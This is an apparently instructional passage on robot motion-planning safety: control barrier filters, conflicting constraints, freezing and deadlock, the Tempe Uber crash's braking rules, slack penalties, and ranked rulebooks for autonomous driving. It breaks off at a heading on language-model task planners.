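*v*² / (2*a*) = 1.5² / 2 = 1.125 metres

Every half second, the robot's planner checks that the next half second of driving is free of collisions. A bed stands across the corridor, 1.5 metres ahead. Another half second at full speed covers 0.75 metres, which is clear, so the planner approves the move. After that move, the bed is 0.75 metres away, but the robot needs 1.125 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the bed at about 0.87 metres per second.

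Every plan the planner approved met the limit, but the planner lacked recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if the problem has a solution now, it will still have one after the robot carries out the first step of that solution. The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. The planner may then approve another half second at full speed only if the bed is at least 1.875 metres away, which allows 0.75 metres for the half second and 1.125 metres for braking. At 1.5 metres the robot has to brake, and it stops 37.5 centimetres from the bed.

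If someone walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, they cover 1.5 metres in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop, so it has to start braking when they are 2.625 metres away. They may also keep walking after it stops, so a standstill is a safe end state only if the designer accepts that a person can walk into a parked robot.

### A filter that runs at every step

Many robots leave this protection to a filter between the planner and the motors. The planner proposes an input *u*₀, such as a speed, and the filter changes it as little as it can. The designer supplies a control barrier function *h*, which is non-negative where the robot is safe. Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

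minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here d*h*/d*t* is how fast *h* changes under the input *u*, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often γ*h* for some positive number γ. The constraint lets *h* fall quickly when the robot is far from danger but not at all when *h* = 0, so the robot cannot cross the boundary. For the usual robot models the constraint is linear in *u*, and a computer can solve the problem in a few milliseconds.

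In the simplest case, the robot sets its speed directly and *h* is its distance *d* from the keep-out zone around a bed. Driving towards the zone at speed *u* shrinks *d* at the rate *u*, so the constraint becomes *u* ≤ γ*d*. With γ = 1 per second, a robot that wants to drive at 1.5 metres per second does so until it is 1.5 metres from the zone. It then slows to 1 metre per second at 1 metre and 0.1 metres per second at 10 centimetres.

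Real robots cannot change speed instantly, and this is how a barrier can contradict an actuator limit. At 1.5 metres per second and 0.9 metres from the zone, *h* = *d* is comfortably positive. But stopping in 0.9 metres takes 1.25 metres per second squared, and the brakes provide 1. A better barrier includes the speed:

*h* = √(2*ad*) − *v*

This is zero at the stopping distance of 1.125 metres and −0.16 at 0.9 metres. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, use a version of this barrier with the relative speed of two robots, or of a robot and a person. They prove that as long as *h* is non-negative and *a* does not exceed the robot's true braking, the robot can always meet any one such constraint by itself.

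For some robots, a safety constraint is very unlikely to conflict with an actuator limit. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (Harms, Jacquet and Alexis, 2025) studies a drone whose thrust cannot fall below a minimum. That limit can conflict with the collision barrier only when the obstacle is above the drone and exactly on its thrust axis, because otherwise the drone can tilt away. Harms and colleagues show that these states have zero volume and that the drone can leave them at once. However, their analysis sets no limit on how fast the drone can turn, so a real drone with an obstacle almost overhead might still be unable to tilt in time.

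### Barriers that contradict each other

Two barriers can conflict even when the robot could easily meet either one. Suppose the robot is in a narrow corridor, 0.3 metres from the keep-out zone of a bed in front. A person comes up behind at 1 metre per second and is 0.4 metres from the robot's own keep-out zone. With γ = 1, the filter has two constraints on the forward speed:

- The bed requires *u* ≤ 0.3.
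- The person requires *u* − 1 ≥ −0.4, so *u* ≥ 0.6.

No speed meets both. Raising γ to 2 changes them to *u* ≤ 0.6 and *u* ≥ 0.2, and the filter has a solution again. Tuning the filter only delays the conflict, though, because the person is using up the remaining 0.7 metres at 1 metre per second. The conflict returns a fifth of a second later, when only 0.5 metres are left.

Conflicts among robots are harder to spot, because every pair can look safe. Suppose three robots are in line in a narrow corridor, each able to brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The middle one stands still, and the other two approach it from opposite sides at 2 metres per second. Each has 1.2 metres left before it reaches the keep-out distance. The barrier for each pair is calculated as if both robots will act to avoid a collision, so *a* is 2 and the result is √(2 × 2 × 1.2) − 2 = 0.19, which is positive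 and so counts as safe. But the outer robots need 2 metres each to stop, and the two gaps total only 2.4 metres. The middle robot can back away from one neighbour only by moving towards the other, so at least one pair will get too close.

Wu and colleagues prove that such states exist for three robots that can move in two dimensions. Even if every robot plans as if it had half its true braking ability, a chain of four robots can still reach a state in which each pair looks safe but a violation is unavoidable.

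They also measured how often conflicts matter, in a simulated warehouse with eight robots and four people who ignore them. A violation here means coming closer than the required distance, which need not be a collision. The filter reduced the share of 40-second episodes containing a violation from 100 percent to between 20 and 40 percent, depending on the robots and loads. With 32 robots in a larger warehouse, the share was 70 percent. They examined the start of 466 violations, and all of them began within a second after a conflict. Only about 2 to 3 percent of all robot steps came that soon after one. The median deepest intrusion was 10 to 17 percent of the required distance. In more than half the cases, the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation began, so braking earlier would not have been enough.

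Their filter logs two kinds of failure separately, which other designers could copy. In a single-constraint failure, no available input meets one particular constraint, even though its barrier is non-negative. This points to an incorrect value for the robot's braking ability. In a conflict, the robot could meet each constraint alone but not all of them together, which points to crowding. The filter then falls back on an input that balances keeping the violations small against staying close to the input the planner requested. In their tests, 98 percent of the infeasible steps were conflicts.

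A robot can also violate a new limit as soon as it takes effect. In the same warehouse, robots have to stay 2 metres from people while carrying hazardous loads, but a robot may already be closer than that when it picks one up. Wu and colleagues made robots delay a pickup until the new limits would hold with some margin. Without this check, 217 pickups in one set of 100 episodes began inside a keep-out zone.

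A controller trained with the filter running cut the rate of infeasible steps by 18 to 41 percent, but 11 to 65 percent of episodes still contained a violation.

### Safe but stuck

A filter that works perfectly can still leave the robot stuck. Suppose a wide reception desk stands between the robot and its goal, and the planner points the robot straight at the goal. At the edge of the keep-out zone, the filter removes the part of the motion directed into the desk and leaves the sideways part. If the robot approaches at 30 degrees from head-on, half its speed is sideways and it slides along the desk. If it approaches head-on, there is no sideways part, so it slows and stops where the filter's correction cancels the planner's forward command. Xue and Figueroa (2026) prove this for robots that can move in any direction in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, and call the stopping point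 an undesirable equilibrium.

This hardly matters behind a round pillar, because only one exact line of approach leads to the resting point and a small disturbance frees the robot. A C-shaped desk is worse, because robots approaching from many directions slide along the inside of the C until they face the goal squarely, and stop there.

Crowds can also freeze a robot. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. A planner that predicts each person's movement separately has to allow for more possible positions the further ahead it looks. In a dense crowd, these positions soon cover every way forward, so the planner concludes that all paths are unsafe, even though people regularly walk through such crowds. Many engineers had tried to solve this by predicting individuals more precisely, but Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect predictions would not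 help. People make room for one another, and a planner that ignores this will find no gap. They modelled the robot and the crowd jointly, and on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, their planner did about as well as the pedestrians or better. However, a robot that relies on people making room is less safe around those who aren't paying attention, such as someone looking at a phone.

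Xue and Figueroa address the resting points by adding one constraint to the filter. When an obstacle blocks the straight line to the goal, the filter traces the obstacle's outline in several directions and picks the one that ends nearest the goal. The constraint then requires the robot to keep at least a minimum speed in that direction. For moving crowds, the filter also projects each person's position forward at their current or predicted velocity as it traces.

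They compared this guided filter with the plain one in simulation. Each cell gives the percentage of runs without a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Planner behind the filter | Hospital, plain | Hospital, guided | Crowd, plain | Crowd, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the goal | 75 / 75 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 40 | 100 / 100 |
| Optimises a short trajectory with penalties | 90 / 15 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 100 |
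| Tries many random trajectories | 100 / 20 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 100 |

The plain filter causes only some of the stalling. With no filter, the two trajectory planners reached the goal in only 5 percent of hospital runs, so their own penalties for approaching obstacles must already have been stopping them.

Xue and Figueroa also tested two planners that build the collision limits into the trajectory optimisation itself. Both froze among the hospital furniture. Neither reached the goal in any run there, and both had few or no collisions. Tests in the hospital alone would have suggested that the planners were safe but overcautious. In the crowd, both reached the goal and collided in every run, averaging 70 infeasible steps per run for one planner and 101 for the other.

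With the plain filter, a real Fetch robot (a wheeled platform with an arm) avoided collisions but never reached the goal, either when it started inside a C-shaped barrier or when a person kept stepping into its path. With the guided filter, it also avoided collisions, and it reached the goal in every run in three of the four set-ups and in 80 percent of runs in the fourth. Each set-up had only five runs, and a motion-tracking system gave the robot exact positions, which a hospital robot would not have.

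The guidance constraint leaves the filter fewer inputs to choose from, and a higher minimum speed leaves fewer still, so preventing freezing can in principle make it more common for no input to satisfy every constraint. Xue and Figueroa's guided filter had no infeasible steps in the runs in the table, but they assume in their proofs that the constraints never contradict one another.

Low speed alone is not a reliable sign of freezing. A robot can also drive back and forth along an obstacle indefinitely without getting past it. An alarm that goes off when the robot is no closer to its goal than it was a few minutes ago catches both problems, but a long, sensible detour will also trigger it.

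### Robots that block one another

When two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor too narrow for passing, each blocks the other's path. Both stop, and both filters return success at every step. An engineer who reads only one robot's log sees an ordinary freeze, so the logs need a common clock and a record of what is blocking each robot.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, treat a deadlock as the same kind of equilibrium that traps a robot behind a desk. They note that small random nudges can get the robots moving but cannot guarantee that they won't lock up again. Methods that guard against deadlock from the start can send robots off course when nothing is near. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute a risk *R* for each robot, which rises as others get closer or approach faster, and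 turn it into a switch:

ζ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*(*R* − *c*)))

The designer chooses *t* and *c*. With *t* = 4 and *c* = 1, the switch is 0.02 when the risk is 0 and 0.98 when the risk is 2. As the switch rises, the robot aims less at its real goal and more at a temporarily rotated one, which takes it out of the standoff. But *R* measures crowding, so a robot in dense traffic that is flowing well may make unnecessary detours.

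Another approach is to decide in advance which robots should give way. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) considers robots whose corridors cross at one place. Only one robot at a time may be in the crossing zone, and the zone's size depends on the robots' stopping distances. A central controller sets all the accelerations and includes a cost that makes some robots yield more readily than others. Because this is a preference, the order can change with circumstances.

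They define a deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped, the controller commands no acceleration and no robot has cleared the zone. They prove that this cannot happen if every stopped robot's own controller calls for it to move and one robot has preference over all the others. When all the robots are stopped, changing their accelerations has no immediate effect on the barrier, so only these requests and preferences determine the accelerations, and the preferred robot starts to move. The proof holds for any number of robots, but it does not cover two robots that get stuck after a third has left.

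The simulations have only two robots, and neither yielding preference led to a collision or a deadlock. When the preferred robot broke down 10 metres before the centre of the crossing, the other went first. If it broke down inside the zone, the other would stop at the edge and wait for someone to move the broken robot. The safety margin is generous, because the zone is sized for braking at 1.02 metres per second squared and the robots can brake at 3.4. At 3 metres per second, the zone allows 4.4 metres for stopping when the robots need only 1.3, which slows traffic at a busy crossing.

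### What the car in Tempe did when it could not avoid a crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published the system's emergency rules and a log of the last seconds before the crash.

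The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and a limit on jerk meant it could change its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision meant exceeding either limit, the system classed the situation as an emergency and held back its braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake at the maximum just to make a crash less severe.

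The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. When the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, it was still travelling at 39 miles per hour.

Judging by the logged speeds, the woman was about 22 metres ahead when the emergency began. Stopping from 43 miles per hour at 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres, so the car could not have stopped in time within that limit. Braking could have made the impact less severe, but the jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed would have removed much of the benefit, because braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the deceleration limit. By a rough calculation, immediate braking within both limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 miles per hour.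 With a jerk limit of 20, which Uber adopted later, it would have been between 20 and 25. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, Todd Humphreys similarly estimates 24 miles per hour, based on 1.3 seconds of emergency braking.

The flaw was in the fallback rule, which ignored impact speed once the system could not avoid a collision. The system braked fully if a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared could just prevent the crash, but slowed only gently if preventing it required slightly more. A planner with a hard limit of "no collision" has the same flaw if it has no rule for an infeasible problem.

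The braking rule was one of several concerns. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and NTSB criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and its decision to put one person in each car instead of two. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, because it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash and kept Volvo's braking system on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

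### A correct limit in a wrong world

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away. Even gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about 100 metres. The system did not brake because it did not predict that anyone would cross the car's path.

The system classed her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two, and later classed her as a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane, and neither would put her in the car's path. NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. For more than four seconds, the car predicted no collision and kept driving. Uber later changed the software to keep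 the earlier positions. It replayed the sensor data through a version with this and other changes, and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

A wrong figure for the robot's own braking causes similar problems. Wu and colleagues simulated a heavy drone flying towards a person who was walking straight at it, but gave the filter the braking figure for an ordinary drone, which can brake harder. With γ = 1, which makes the filter start braking early, single-constraint failures appeared in 1 percent of the encounters and the drone always kept the required distance of one metre. With γ = 30, they appeared in every encounter, and in 48 percent the drone came too close, once within 0.75 metres. With the correct figure, there were no failures or violations at any setting. A wrong braking figure can therefore go unnoticed in a cautious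 filter until someone tunes it for speed, so even a rare single-constraint failure is worth investigating.

Missing limits leave no such record in the log. Wu and colleagues also tested a filter with a hand-written table of distances for the robots and loads known at design time. Violations occurred in 20 percent of episodes with the original team and in 99 percent when the robots carried a new kind of hazardous load, because the table had no entry for that load and the filter applied a default of 0.8 metres instead of 2. The log contained no single-constraint failures. To catch this kind of error, an engineer has to measure the distances between robots and people independently of the filter and compare them with the written safety requirements, not the filter's own list.

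## Which limit gives way: slack, ranked rules and minimum violation

When a robot cannot meet all its limits, even stopping may break one of them, so its designer has to decide in advance which limit gives way. The planner can penalize plans for exceeding a limit, drop some limits, or follow a ranking and give up the least important limit first.

### Slack at a price

In the soft constraint described earlier, the overrun is called a slack variable. With *s* ≥ 0 as the slack and ρ as the price per contact, the hospital's problem is

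minimise time + ρ*s* subject to contacts ≤ 5 + *s*

This problem has a solution whenever any route is open. In planners that adjust a continuous trajectory, it adds only one variable per limit.

If ρ is high enough, *s* stays at zero whenever some plan meets the limit, so the planner behaves as if the limit were hard. Engineers call such a penalty exact. For the hospital, ρ has to exceed

(time of the fastest route within the limit − time of the other route) / (the other route's contacts above 5)

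for every route that is over the limit. In a convex problem the threshold is the limit's Lagrange multiplier at the best plan, which is the time the robot would save per extra contact if the designer loosened the limit slightly.

The threshold changes with the routes that are open:

| Open routes | Fastest within the limit | ρ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| All | B, 90 seconds | 6 |
| All but B | C, 100 seconds | 8 |
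| A, D and E | E, 160 seconds | 50 |

Suppose the designer tests the planner with every route open, finds that the threshold for ρ is 6, and sets ρ to 10 to leave a margin. One day B and C are closed. A scores 60 + 10 × 5 = 110, D scores 120 and E scores 160, so the robot takes A and makes twice the permitted number of contacts, although E is open and meets the limit. Above five contacts, the score is an ordinary weighted sum with ρ as the weight. The settings file still lists a limit of five, so people may not notice that the robot is again accepting extra contacts to save time.

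The penalty ρ also matters when no route meets the limit. If only A and D are open and the robot must take one of them, it takes D, which exceeds the limit by less, only if ρ is above 12.5.

An engineer can detect a slack penalty that is too low by logging each case where the slack is positive and searching again with the slack fixed at zero. If that search finds a plan, the robot exceeded the limit unnecessarily. The planner can also avoid using a penalty by solving twice, first to find the smallest possible slack and then to minimise time with the slack fixed at that value.

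Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, deliberately gave up exactness. Their driving controller sorts its rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency) and penalises the square of each tier's slack, using weights that differ by orders of magnitude. Only the bounds on acceleration, steering and speed are hard, so collision avoidance is a soft rule, though it has the largest weight.

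Squared penalties made the solver much more reliable, but like any smooth penalty, they barely penalize small overruns. With a weight of 10,000, an overrun of 0.01 adds a penalty of 1, the same as an overrun of 1 in a tier with a weight of 1. As Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge, a large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can still outweigh a safety violation. All the rules in a tier also share one slack at each time step, which keeps the problem small. But once one safety rule is exceeded, the others in its tier can be exceeded by up to the same amount with no added penalty.

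The controller solved its problem in a median of 28 milliseconds. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared it with a replay of the human driver on sixteen safety and traffic rules, using 150 simulated scenarios from recorded traffic. The controller's average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points lower, but its compliance was 2.9 points lower on keeping off non-traversable surfaces and 2.3 points lower on speed limits, mostly in the hardest scenarios. The average is the wrong measure for those scenarios, because they are where rules conflict and the weights matter most. The controller logs how far it exceeds each rule's limit at every cycle, so an engineer can look up which rule gave way.

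### Dropping limits

Slack can spread a conflict over many limits. Suppose two people ahead of a robot each require its forward speed to be at most 0.3 metres per second, and a robot coming up behind requires at least 0.6. With equal squared penalties on the three violations, the planner chooses 0.4 and breaks all three limits. It could instead drop the limit for the robot behind and keep both limits for the people.

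Finding the largest set of limits that the robot can meet together is NP-hard. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast approximate method for limits that are linear in the robot's control input, as control barrier constraints usually are. The method is based on Farkas' lemma, which states that whenever a set of linear limits is impossible to meet, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up gives a false statement. In the example, *u* ≤ 0.3 and −*u* ≤ −0.6 add up to 0 ≤ −0.3, which is false.

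Rousseas and colleagues turn this into a small linear program that tests whether a set of limits is feasible and gives each limit a number. The controller starts with the hard limits, which they assume are always compatible. It solves the program, restores every dropped limit whose number is zero or positive, and repeats until none are left to restore. Each restored limit is guaranteed to be compatible with the rest, but the method can miss a larger compatible set. A slower version restores or drops one limit at a time, starting with the one that seems to matter least to feasibility.

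Both versions were tested in 50 simulated environments. Each had 100 circular zones for a robot to avoid, and half of the zones moved. The times are for one decision.

| Method | Zones dropped, average | Zones dropped, highest | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore several at once | 2.1% | 14% | 38 ms | 50 ms |
| One at a time | 2.0% | 15% | 48 ms | 67–75 ms |
| Earlier method using slack | 2.2% | 29% | 36 ms | 175 ms |
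| Earlier method using Lagrange multipliers | 13.6% | 51% | 48 ms | 91 ms |

The new methods' average is barely better than that of the best earlier method, and they are slightly slower. They do better in the worst case, which matters more for a controller that has to respond on time.

These methods count all limits equally. In the simulations, reaching the goal within 30 seconds was a hard limit and avoiding the zones was a soft one, so the robot would enter a zone to arrive on time. A hospital would want the robot to arrive late rather than enter a zone. It could rank its limits by importance and have the controller go down the list, keeping each limit that is compatible with those already kept. This takes one feasibility test per limit.

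Once the controller drops a limit, nothing bounds how badly the robot breaks it. If the limit for the robot behind is dropped, the planner may choose a speed of 0.1 metres per second, even though 0.3 would satisfy the limit for the people ahead just as well and leave the robot behind more room. A designer can prevent this by keeping a penalty for breaking each dropped limit.

### Strict ranking

With a strict ranking, the planner minimises the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If contacts rank first and time second, the hospital robot chooses route E, which has the fewest contacts and takes 160 seconds. If the designer treats differences of up to 1 contact as ties, every route with at most 1.2 contacts ties with E. The robot then chooses the fastest of these, route C, which has 1 contact and takes 100 seconds.

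On a graph with costs that add, exact ranking takes little computation. The planner can run Dijkstra's algorithm and compare contacts first and time only when contacts are equal. Adding the same leg to two paths never changes which is better, so the planner needs to keep only one path per place. This no longer works with a tolerance, such as allowing one extra contact. The planner then has to find the lowest number of contacts first and search for the fastest route with at most one more. That second search has a limit on contacts, so it has to keep several paths per place.

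The planner has to measure the tolerance from the best available value, because comparing routes in pairs can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose a new route has 1.8 contacts and takes 80 seconds. It beats C because the two tie on contacts and the new route is faster. C beats E for the same reason. But E has 1.6 fewer contacts than the new route, which exceeds the tolerance, so E beats the new route.

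For a fixed list of routes, a weighted sum gives the same result as a strict ranking if the weight on contacts is large enough. Here, any weight above 75 gives E. But if the list gains a route with 0.19 contacts that takes 1,000 seconds, a strict ranking ranks it above E, while the weighted sum does so only at weights above 84,000.

Razzaq and colleagues prove that if costs can be any non-negative real numbers, no real-valued score orders every pair of plans as a strict ranking does. Suppose such a score existed, with lower values better. For each number of contacts *x*, the scores of a plan with *x* contacts and 0 seconds and a plan with *x* contacts and 1 second mark the ends of an interval. If *x* is less than *y*, both plans with *x* contacts must score lower than both plans with *y*, so their intervals cannot overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, and because the intervals are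 separate, these fractions are all different. Each value of *x* would then have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more non-negative real numbers than fractions.

The proof does not apply to whole numbers with a known maximum. If no cost exceeds *M*, the score

(*M* + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ *c*₁ + (*M* + 1)ⁿ⁻² *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

gives exactly the strict ranking. Suppose the hospital records contacts in tenths and time in whole seconds, and nothing exceeds 160. Each tenth of a contact then costs 161 and each second costs 1. Avoiding a tenth of a contact is always worth it, because no route can be more than 160 seconds faster. With three objectives, the weights are 25,921, 161 and 1.

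### Tolerances with two objectives and with three

Planners that sample continuous motions almost never produce exact ties. One path might keep 2.000 metres from obstacles and a much shorter one 1.999 metres. If clearance is ranked first, an exact comparison picks the longer path, so the lower-ranked objective has almost no influence. Razzaq and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance in the comparison. They show that with two objectives, the result can be worse on the first by at most the tolerance plus the planner's own error, and that this loss shrinks as the tolerance does.

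With three objectives the argument breaks down. Suppose the hospital ranks contacts with people first, contacts with furniture second and time third, with tolerances of 0.1 and 1 on the first two:

| Plan | Contacts with people | Contacts with furniture | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.00 | 10 | 100 |
| M | 1.05 | 4 | 900 |
| N | 1.08 | 5 | 850 |

An exact ranking returns L. With the tolerances, all three plans tie on contacts with people. M then has the fewest contacts with furniture, so the planner keeps only plans with at most 5 furniture contacts. This removes L, and the robot takes N, which is 750 seconds slower than L. A tolerance of 0.01 on contacts with people would make the planner return L again, but Razzaq and colleagues show that in general there is no bound on how much worse the last objective can get.

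Whether N is a mistake depends on what the tolerance means. If the hospital doesn't care about 0.08 more contacts with people, N is a reasonable answer, since it avoids half the contacts with furniture and furniture outranks time. If the tolerance only absorbs sampling error, the planner has missed the right plan. For three or more objectives, Razzaq and colleagues suggest approximating the whole Pareto front, because L is always on it.

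They built LEXSST for two objectives. It works like COSST, their planner for hard limits, but in each neighbourhood it keeps only the undominated states whose first cost is within the tolerance of the best found there. They tested it in a workspace with two corridors, ranking clearance above path length. The upper corridor had slightly more clearance, and the lower one gave a shorter path. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.01 on length gave paths of widely varying length, and with a weight of 0.05 it favoured the lower corridor. LEXSST consistently took the upper corridor and kept the path short. A weight between 0.01 and 0.05 might have worked, but nobody could have known which one beforehand.

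### Rulebooks

Real traffic has too many rules for anyone to rank every pair with confidence. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed a format that lets designers leave some pairs unranked.

Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a plan breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. Two rules may be ranked one above the other, ranked equally, or left unranked relative to each other. One plan is at least as good as another if every rule on which it does worse is outranked by a rule on which it does better.

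For example, suppose a car comes up behind a stopped vehicle and has four possible plans. In the table, a 1 means the plan breaks the rule.

| Plan | Blocked | Too close to the vehicle | Crosses the lane line | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | short |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer |
| Cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

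Suppose being blocked is the most serious violation, path length matters least, and clearance and lane keeping are not ranked against each other. Stopping is the worst option, and swinging wide is worse than simply crossing the line. Squeezing past and crossing the line are incomparable, so the planner may do either. The car crosses the line if the designer ranks clearance above lane keeping, and squeezes past if the ranking is reversed. Censi and colleagues got both behaviours from their planner by swapping the order of these two rules.

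Strict ranking is the special case in which all the rules form a single order from most to least important. If no rule outranks another, the comparison reduces to dominance, and the best plans are those on the Pareto front. Designers can also merge rules of equal rank into one by adding them with weights. They can then weigh comfort against noise but rank collision avoidance above both, so that no amount of either outweighs a collision. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats a weighted sum as a rulebook whose rules are all equally important. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead compares the worst violation within the highest class of rules that the plans break, so a plan whose worst violation in that class is 0.1 beats one with 0.4.

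Censi and colleagues' method has "no concept of infeasibility", so even if every option is terrible, the car picks the least terrible one. This only works if the rules measure how severe a violation is. They suggest scoring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy the person receives, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes. If a rule counted only whether a collision happens, all crashes would score the same, which would repeat the flaw in Uber's emergency rules.

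The ranking can also have unpleasant results. In one simulated test, a car driving at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the vehicle at a lower speed. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic, accepting a harder crash to avoid being at fault. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations should set such priorities after public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers. Their own software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200.

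### Minimum-violation planning

Minimum-violation planning searches for the plan that breaks the rules least, according to their ranking. Strict ranking works better with rule violations than with raw costs such as travel time, because every plan that keeps a rule scores exactly zero on it. Ties are therefore common, and the planner uses lower-ranked rules to break them.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, round each violation to one of a few levels and pack the levels into a single whole number. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The collision rule has levels 0 and 1, progress has levels 0 to 6 and lane keeping has levels 0 to 3. These need one, three and two binary digits, so the score is

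32 × collision level + 4 × progress level + lane level

| Plan | Levels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Pass without fully returning | 0, 1, 2 | 6 |
| Pass and stay out of the lane | 0, 1, 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane with little progress | 0, 5, 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1, 4, 0 | 48 |

The planner minimises only this number, so it solves one problem however many rules there are. The usual alternative is to optimise the rules one at a time, holding each result fixed while optimising the next.

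Halder and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with twelve rules. The single-score approach took 0.38 seconds on average. The one-at-a-time scheme failed to find a plan in 51.3 percent of the scenarios and averaged 4.9 seconds in the rest. In principle it should never fail, because the plan from each stage meets all the conditions for the next, so the failures came from the search and do not prove that the rules conflicted. When both approaches found a plan, the plans were nearly equal in quality.

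The 0.38 seconds is longer than the 0.2-second time step in these tests, and more than ten times the median for the controller with squared penalties. That controller is faster because it gives up the guarantee that a lower rule never outweighs a higher one. Halder and colleagues also recorded collisions in these scenarios only as "yes" or "no", so their planner did not directly distinguish mild crashes from severe ones. They note that a designer could use more than two levels, and they suggest that a safety operator or an automatic check should approve any plan that breaks rules before the car carries it out.

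*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses gradients to optimise a fully ranked rulebook. It reports that this method did at least as well on average as the one-at-a-time scheme in 150 ordinary driving scenarios, and better in 13 of 15 variants in which another car cut in.

### When a trivial gain decides everything

Critics of strict ranking object that it can give up the whole task for a tiny gain in safety. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with two plans whose violations of the higher and lower rules are (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). A strict ranking picks the first, which reduces the higher rule's violation by 0.001 but makes the lower rule's violation fifty times as large. If the hospital robot ranks avoiding contact first and is allowed to stay parked, it never makes a delivery, because staying parked causes no contacts.

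Tolerances and levels resolve most of this objection. With a tolerance of 1 contact per thousand trips, staying parked ties with E and C, and the robot takes C. With a tolerance of 0.1, even E is too risky and the robot stays parked. The tolerance determines whether the hospital gets its samples, so it deserves as much scrutiny as a hard limit.

Levels can also make the planner favor a lower-ranked rule over a higher-ranked one. When Halder and colleagues gave eight rules five levels each in a simple test problem, the planner broke the second-ranked rule more than it had to, which allowed it to keep the third. Using more levels reduced such errors, but it also meant that smaller differences could determine which plan was chosen. Any scheme with levels can still separate the two plans above if a boundary falls between them, for example at 3.0055.

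A hard limit has a boundary too, since 5.1 contacts fail and 5 pass. At least somebody chose that figure and can defend it. This suggests ranking overruns of agreed limits first and the raw costs only after them. The hospital could use this order:

1. contacts above 5 per thousand trips
2. seconds above 120
3. contacts
4. seconds

Normally B and C exceed neither limit, and the robot takes C because it has fewer contacts. If B and C close, it takes E and arrives 40 seconds late. If E also closes, both remaining routes exceed the contact limit, so the robot stays parked and the ward has to send someone with the samples.

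## Task planners built on language models

The planners described so far need their goals and rules written in a formal notation. Hospital staff would rather type "Take these samples to the lab, and get rid of the waste first." A large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, can turn such an instruction into a plan.

### From an instruction to robot actions

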